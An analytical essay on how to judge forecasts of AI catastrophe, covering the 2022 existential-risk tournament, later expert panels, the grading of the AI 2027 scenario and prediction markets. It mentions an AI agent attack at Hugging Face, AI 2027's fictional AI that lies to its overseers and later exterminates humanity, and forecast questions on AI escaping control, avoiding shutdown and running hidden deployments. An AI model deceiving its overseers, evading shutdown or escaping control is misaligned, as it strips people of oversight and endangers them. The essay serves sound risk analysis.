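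From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, but for dates after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, because the outcomes were too far off to wait for.

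In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The figures below are medians, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The AI rows include only the AI experts, about 30 people.

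| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of discussion hardly changed that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when the risk of an embarrassing result is far away. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The format may also help explain why discussion changed so little. One participant recalled that comments from others often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details.

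Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only 1.03 to 1. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The tournament therefore included many short-term questions, so that the institute could later check whether the people who did well on them held a particular view about extinction.

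The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the questions. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who think about probabilities more often, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.

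### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three of these concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

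| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes are not independent, because whatever makes AI better at one mathematics test tends to make it better at the others. Multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while treating them as a single surprise gives about 2.5 to 1 (24.6 against 9.7). The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower end. It measures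 how well the groups foresaw AI progress, which is only one part of a forecast of extinction.

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters' results look rather like those of someone who always expects technology to move more slowly than its enthusiasts say, since that person would have done badly on AI and well on hydrogen.

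The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the level of a participant in the bottom 3%.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

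The failure to beat the trend line matters for catastrophe forecasts because extinction has no past trend to extend. A forecast that assumes no change always predicts survival, so it will score well every year until extinction happens.

### What a correlation near zero can rule out

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A strongly negative correlation would have meant that more accurate forecasters tended to see less danger.

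With n people, the uncertainty in a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√(n − 3). For 169 people that is 0.078, and the usual 95% range extends about twice that far on each side. So if the measured correlation was exactly zero, the true one probably lies between −0.15 and 0.15, which rules out a strong link. Squaring 0.15 gives about 0.02, so differences in measured accuracy could account for only about 2% of the variation in people's estimates of the risk. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters worry either more or less about the risk.

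There could still be a link between skill and worry, because a person's score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck weakens any measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill (an invented figure), the measured correlation would be half the true one, because the square root of a quarter is a half. A true correlation of 0.3 could then have gone unnoticed. The range is also much wider for small groups, running from about −0.36 to 0.36 for the 30 or so AI experts alone.

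Two real links between short-term accuracy and views on extinction could also have cancelled out. People who expect little to change would have done well on most of the 38 questions and probably think extinction is unlikely, while people who expect rapid AI progress would have done well on the AI questions and probably think extinction is more likely. Combining all the questions would hide both patterns, and there were too few AI questions to measure the second one well.

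Another problem with using this correlation to judge whether short-term skill helps in forecasting extinction is that it compares forecasters' short-term accuracy with their opinions about extinction, which nobody can check against the truth. Suppose the true risk is 3%, every skilled forecaster says 3%, and the unskilled ones are split evenly between 1% and 5%. The skilled forecasters are exactly right and the others are all wrong, but the correlation between skill and estimate is zero. In that case, one sign of skill would be that the best forecasters agree with one another more closely than the rest do.

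### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Almost all evidence about forecasting skill concerns short periods. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed forecasts of ten years or more and found that vague wording often made it hard or impossible to judge whether the old ones had come true. One of the few exceptions is a small study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to forecast which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked whose borders would change. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022.

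Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists in nuclear proliferation beat well-educated generalists, but that specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, scored each group by the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, while scores on borders had fallen to 0.75 from 0.86 at five years.

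The specialists' 25-year forecasts averaged 71% for Pakistan, 72% for North Korea and 75% for India, all of which tested nuclear weapons. The generalists gave each a little over 50%. Both groups put Iran near 50%, and Iran had not declared a weapon by 2022.

Some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The follow-up suggests that expertise helps when an event has regular causes that specialists can learn. A country needs certain materials, engineers and a motive to build a nuclear bomb, and by 1997 specialists had half a century of cases to study. Borders, by contrast, change for many local reasons. Extinction by AI has no past cases, so specialists have had no chance to learn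 which conditions lead to it.

The study also contains a direct warning about extinction forecasts. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists got the better score. Tetlock and his colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73, even though neither group's reasoning would have been different. The score for the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for AI could reverse in the same way.

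### The people who expected rapid progress

The 2022 participants underestimated AI, so people who are more worried about it might forecast better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter or posts of AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave such AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

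The forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks were good. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for a programming benchmark (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against 82%). They expected the annual revenue rate of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

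This counters the accusation that worried people simply exaggerate what AI can do, because they underestimated it on revenue and cybersecurity. It doesn't show that they forecast better than sceptics, since few sceptics took part, and a one-year forecast is easier than the three-year forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Short-term accuracy again did not distinguish the two groups, as people in the survey who expected very powerful AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

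Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 participants, but the Hugging Face break-in later surprised her. She had predicted how capable the systems would be much better than how they would behave, and forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting both.

### What experts and superforecasters think now

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in an early survey the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered that survey, which closed in mid-September 2025. Fourteen months later an Anthropic mathematician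 released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The company's AI had found the proof with the mathematician's guidance, and a community of proof-checking specialists certified it the day after its release.

The 60% forecast was on the correct side of 50%, but the proof came surprisingly early. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026. They probably thought the proof was more likely to come in later years, which would make the early proof even more surprising.

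The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. On a ten-point scale that compares AI with past technologies, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 in the nine months to spring 2026, and the experts' rose by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the report as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost, is now 2047, and the experts' is 2050. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model had already reached three hours and six minutes when the survey closed in May.

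The newest survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its results, including the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
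|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapid" means that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Experts who become convinced that this is happening should, by their own numbers, multiply their risk estimate for 2100 by up to five. They would still see a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of that size.

Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If a disaster of this size happens, it will match what most of the panel expected and will be little evidence about whether AI will cause extinction.

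*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's experts, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had estimated 0.35% and 5%. The newer estimate for 2050 is lower even though AI progressed faster than the 2022 group expected, most likely because different people answered. The new panel includes many economists, while the old one drew heavily on effective altruists.

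The institute now also publishes catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

### How much the missed benchmarks matter

The superforecasters' poor results on AI can support two opposite conclusions. The first is that they have lost their authority on the subject. In 2022 some of the teams that gave low estimates argued that AI progress might need new breakthroughs and that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Events have since weakened these arguments. The 0.38% figure, still quoted as the verdict of the world's best forecasters, rested partly on an expectation of slower progress than has occurred.

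The other conclusion is that a wrong forecast of a mathematics score is weak evidence about extinction. Olympiad results do not affect the sceptical teams' other arguments, which were that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Their answers make it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance.

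| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, no condition | 2% | 0.225% | 9 to 1 |
| Any extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 to 1 |

The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold when they assumed AGI would arrive, so their doubts about AI progress had been holding it down. But the gap between them and the experts only narrowed from ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI is built, which benchmark scores can't settle. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ slightly and only about 20 experts answered.

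People who believed the superforecasters' low figure because they doubted AI progress should therefore raise their estimate several-fold. People who believed it because they think AI would not or could not kill everyone have learned much less from the benchmarks, and the behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face is more relevant to them.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. Humanity's survival until then will again be almost useless as evidence, because the AI experts gave a 0.02% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%.

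A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The question is easy to resolve because it depends on one person's judgment, but for the same reason it is not an ideal measure of AI.

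Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software. The answers could show whether AI is changing the economy as much as the benchmarks suggest, which the early results could not test. Questions on global temperature, deaths in epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons will show whether the superforecasters' cautious forecasts outside AI continue to be accurate.

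The institute can then compare people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight. If the same people do well at both, that would be the first good sign from this group that skill lasts beyond the short term. A link between accuracy on the AI questions and higher or lower estimates of extinction would be more informative than the combined correlation from 2025. More resolved questions will reduce the luck in each person's score, but there will still be at most 169 people, so the margin of error for a correlation near zero will remain at least about 0.15 in either direction.

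## Grading the intermediate steps of a predicted catastrophe

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered questions about mathematics scores and about extinction, but they didn't have to say how one might lead to the other. A scenario describes a series of events, each causing the next, so readers can check the early events years before the last one is due. The best test case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. The team aimed for accuracy and wanted to be specific enough for others to judge later who had been right.

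### What AI 2027 predicted

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 its AI agents are useful but unreliable. In 2026 they speed up its research, and China gathers its AI chips at one enormous site to catch up. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. In August it has one that beats the best humans at every part of AI research, and in December it has a superintelligence. Meanwhile its staff discover that their AI has lied about research that could have exposed its real aims, and the news leaks.

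The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AI wins the government's trust and builds an economy run by robots. In mid-2030 it kills everyone, first with biological weapons and then with drones that hunt down the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, outside researchers help the company build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, and humanity survives.

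A headline in the business magazine Inc. read "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In both versions of *AI 2027*, humanity survives past that year, and in one it is never wiped out. The year 2027 was the team's tentative date for superhuman AI. On the day of publication Alexander asked, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that about four in five of the futures he considered possible would be slower.

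The team's foreword gives 2027 as their modal year, the single most likely one. A modal year can differ from the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose someone gives AI that matches human experts a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years (all invented numbers). The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75% chance that the AI arrives after 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says several newspapers made the group's change of mind look larger than it was by comparing its old modal year with its new median.

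The team also expected to get many details wrong. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), team member Eli Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI developing the particular goals it has in the story. Even if ten independent details each had an 80% chance, all ten would come true only about 11% of the time. One wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence against the general picture.

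The race ending also describes the years before the killing as calm. Diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who had warned about AI become "the butt of jokes" because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. A calm 2029 therefore would not count against this ending. But the ending also has factories making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, so a calm 2029 without those robots would be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong.

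### How the team graded its own scenario

The team writes a detailed story, measures how fast events are moving compared with it, and then adjusts the remaining dates to match. If a step was due six months after publication and came after eight, the pace is 75%. To adjust a later date, the team divides the time between publication and that date by the pace. Superintelligence was due 32 months after April 2025, so at a pace of 65% it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029.

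In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The results were uneven across individual predictions.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
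| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The supply of computing power was mostly on schedule, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule too, but thought the race between companies was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months. The real leader was at most about two months ahead.

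In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that real events were moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as its working figure. It also reported some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The fictional company OpenBrain has also secured itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff, which the team thought no real company had done. The largest numerical miss was in how many people named AI as an important public issue.

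The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work was 2028. By January 2026 it was December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. Then AI's programming ability grew faster than they expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

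The latest change was much larger. In November METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

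Unlike preachers who keep postponing the end of the world, these forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier. They gave reasons each time and had published ranges wide enough to cover both moves, so this is not the usual excuse about timing. But the acceleration surprised them badly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an acceleration by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Underestimating it was still an error, and that error should reduce confidence in the new dates as well as the old ones.

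The new dates also depend heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report from others who changed their forecasts and from many sceptics. Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. These changes are not all separate evidence, since most of them are responses to the same report.

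### What the percentages depend on

The February figure of 65% comes from averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and the team did not want that subject to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The choice was sensible and lowered the team's own grade, but the same events can be scored 65% or 84% depending on the method.

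The grade for coding tasks depends on which version of the forecast counts. METR measures how long a programming task AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a person would need. Progress on this measure was 104% of the pace in the team's model but 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the published graph in April 2025, so a strict grader would use 66%.

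The most important measure in the story is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that drives everything that happens in 2027. In February this came out at only 17% of the predicted pace, as a writer at the AI blog Second Thoughts pointed out. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when the story begins. The speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower start. Nine months later, a closely related measure put events ahead of the story. Anyone who had rejected the scenario because of the 17%, or accepted it because of the revenue, would have been relying on one of several measures that gave mixed results.

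The rise from 65% in February to 75% in August also comes partly from a change in what the team graded. In August they dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and those about computing power in late 2025. This makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging how good the forecasters are, since misses should stay on their record. Whether voters care about AI does not make the technology improve faster, so it could also be left out of an estimate of dates, but it should count in a grade of the story because the story included it.

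Someone unconnected to the team has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to test. A supporter and a critic could draw different accurate success rates from this list, depending on which predictions they counted. Of all 53, 27 (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 26% were confirmed. The 27 make up 61% of the list without the nine untestable predictions, and 87% without the "emerging" ones as well.

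Like the team's own grading, the outside tracker rates many capabilities as late, but it also rates several dangers as early. In the scenario, an AI becomes an expert hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that one of its models had found thousands of unknown security flaws. The tracker's owner is independent but not neutral, because they started it after finding the scenario persuasive and wanted others to take it seriously. The AI Futures Project had an even stronger reason to be generous because it was grading its own forecast, but it published its calculations, and some of its choices lowered its score.

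Vague predictions are the easiest to grade generously. According to the scenario, companies in late 2025 would "frequently" update their models, and the team marked this correct. One reader, who had pictured daily or weekly updates, objected that nobody had defined "frequently". The team admitted that another passage, on how companies train AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. Counting such items raises the share of correct predictions without showing any forecasting skill.

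*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported in the autumn of 2025 that *AI 2027*'s predictions for the middle of that year had been "substantially vindicated" and that progress was about a month behind the forecast. Its writer conceded that these were the easiest predictions to verify. They also looked only a few months ahead. Someone who then said that events had proved *AI 2027* right would be making a claim of vindication, which means declaring a forecaster proved right before the main event has happened or the forecast's horizon has ended.

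People can make a vague forecast more precise before its date arrives, even if someone else made it. Anthropic had predicted that extremely powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what people should see if that was right, and predicts that events will clearly refute it by the middle of 2027. It also describes a weaker outcome to expect instead, in which AI perhaps doubles the speed of research engineering and usually completes tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. The piece notes that Anthropic's statements only sometimes sounded like a probability above 50%. Unless the company clarifies this, nobody will be able to say how large its mistake was.

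### Why correct steps do not prove the ending

Suppose two forecasters consider the same series of steps, in which AI takes over AI research and a company then finds that its AI is working against it. The first gives these steps a 20% chance of happening by a certain date, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The second gives them a 5% chance, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if they happen. A third expects rapid progress as much as the first does but thinks people would handle it. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes there is no other route to catastrophe.

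| Forecaster | Steps happen | Catastrophe if they do | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Sceptical | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Optimistic | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

If the steps happen, that favours the worried forecaster over the sceptic by 4 to 1, because the worried forecaster gave them a 20% chance and the sceptic 5%. It favours the optimist over the sceptic by the same amount, and it doesn't separate the worried forecaster from the optimist. The worried forecaster then puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, while the sceptic and the optimist each put it at 2%. The gap between the worried forecaster and the sceptic grows from 9.9 percentage points to 48.

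The worried forecaster's overall estimate of the danger was initially 100 times the sceptic's. Disagreement about the steps accounted for a factor of 4, and disagreement about what follows them for a factor of 25. Events have settled the first disagreement as far as one outcome can, but have left the second unchanged. The sceptic would have to admit that the danger is now 20 times greater than it seemed, but could still think the worried forecaster badly wrong.

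If being right about the steps shows better judgment about everything, an onlooker who first trusted the worried forecaster and the sceptic equally should now trust the worried one four times as much, which gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. If foreseeing technical progress has nothing to do with foreseeing what AI does afterwards, the onlooker should still weigh their opinions on the last link equally, which gives 26%. The right estimate is probably in between. Cotra forecast AI's abilities well but the Hugging Face attack still surprised her, which suggests the lower part of that range.

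The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event until the autumn of 2027, so no result before then can show which ending is more likely. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that the scenario is really two stories, an ordinary one that runs until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. The reader is right that the first does not imply the second. *AI 2027* itself compares predicting superhuman AI to predicting how a third world war would go.

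The writer at Second Thoughts suggested that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect complications make the same predictions until very powerful AI arrives. Lifland objected that anyone who looked carefully would find plenty of evidence before then, and the writer softened the claim to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". METR's November report is evidence for Lifland's view, because a doubling in the speed of progress is much more likely if the explosive view is right. But the report is much weaker evidence about whether AI would then kill people.

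It would be more decisive if the steps did not happen than if they did. If the date passes without them, that favours the sceptic over the worried forecaster by only 1.19 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 95% chance and the forecaster gave it 80%. But it rules out the catastrophe by that date, since neither saw another way for it to happen. In reality there are always other routes, and a forecaster who has not listed them beforehand can easily invent one.

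### Choosing questions that would change somebody's mind

People choose most intermediate steps because they are easy to check. It would be better to choose steps whose results would change people's estimates of the final outcome. Researchers call the final outcome the ultimate question and a helpful intermediate question a crux. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can find cruxes, gives the example of whether America will have a recession within two years. Two candidate cruxes are whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives. The answer to the first would probably change most people's estimates of a recession more.

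A crux has to be able to move the estimate, and the outcome has to be uncertain. One simple measure of both is the average size of the change it will cause. Write U for the ultimate event and C for the crux. The average change is

P(C) × |P(U | C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U | not C) − P(U)|.

For the police call-outs at AI companies, with the invented numbers used earlier, the average change is 0.9 percentage points. Suppose that someone with the same 10% estimate of catastrophe gives a 20% chance that, by 2030, AI agents will escape their makers' control and keep themselves running for a month. If this would raise the estimate to 25%, the estimate must fall to 6.25% if it doesn't happen, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%. The average change is 6 points, so this question is more than six times as informative as the one about the police. A question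 about whether AI will kill a million people next year would move the estimate enormously if the answer were yes, but a no is so likely that the average change is tiny.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed to find events that would change experts' views of the risk from AI. An interviewer asked each expert which events would change their view most, then supposed that one of them had happened and asked what would matter next, so the answers formed a branching tree. The risk in question was that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters.

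The generalists estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast. By that measure, the experts' questions for 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. This shows that the questions people usually follow are poorly chosen for judging extinction risk. The ninefold figure is less certain, because only a few people rated the questions, and they were guessing how they would react to events that had not happened.

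Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the ultimate question and the four best indicators on a public forecasting site. Visitors can estimate how likely extinction would be if an indicator came true and if it did not. Their answers are recorded before the event, so they cannot decide afterwards that it never mattered. A news story has no such record, so people decide what it means after seeing it.

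### When worried and sceptical forecasters look for a test together

The institute also tried to find questions that would bring opponents closer together. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on comparing people's views of the world, describes the basic method, in which organisers ask everyone many conditional questions about the same ultimate question and see which conditions matter to each person.

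The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), had 22 participants. The worried group were all experts on AI or related dangers, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two sides had mostly argued through written comments in the 2022 tournament, but in this study the organisers had them work together to find the questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds most.

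One of the best questions from the study was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This resembles Cotra's forecast that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment by February 2027, so it may be answered soon. But the participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study.

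This follows partly from conservation of expected evidence. If a worried person and a sceptic agree on how likely an observation is, the difference between their estimates must stay the same on average, though a "yes" may widen it and a "no" may narrow it, as with the 48-point gap above. A question can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree beforehand about how likely each answer is. The two groups disagreed much less about the next few years than about what AI would do later in the century.

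The sceptics and the worried group were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about whether the worst would happen within this century, and questions that resolve by 2030 can't provide much evidence about the decades after that.

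## Bets, markets and scores that need no outcome

Prediction markets seem to offer a way to measure the risk of AI catastrophe without waiting until 2100, because traders bet money on their forecasts and the price is public. One contract might pay $1 if AI has killed everyone by the end of 2035, and another might pay $1 if anyone is still alive. If the first costs 10 cents, people usually read the price as a 10% chance of extinction by that date.

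For extinction, that price is a poor measure of what traders believe. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% should value the survival contract at 90 cents, leaving interest aside, but she has good reason to buy it even at 97 cents. If people survive, she makes 3 cents. If everyone dies, she loses 97 cents that she could not have used anyway. A trader who puts the risk at 50% has the same reason to buy. Such purchases push the price of the extinction contract towards zero, whatever the traders believe. Their only reasons not to buy are the interest they would give up and the wish to spend the money sooner.

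Some market questions exclude extinction. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong. It resolves as "N/A" if every human dies within two years of the economy becoming mostly automated. The rule is sensible, but it means that the price reflects only futures with survivors.

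Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, compete for points. They too do best by entering a lower risk of extinction than they believe, and some have joked about doing this. The points are so far in the future that they probably give people little reason to lie or to think hard, so the site depends on its users' honesty.

Readers raised the same worry about the 2022 tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* replies that most of the prize money was for other things, such as predicting smaller disasters that might lead to extinction.

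### Paying the pessimist first

Bettors can avoid part of the problem if the person who predicts doom is paid up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. If the world does end, Yudkowsky will already have had the use of the $100.

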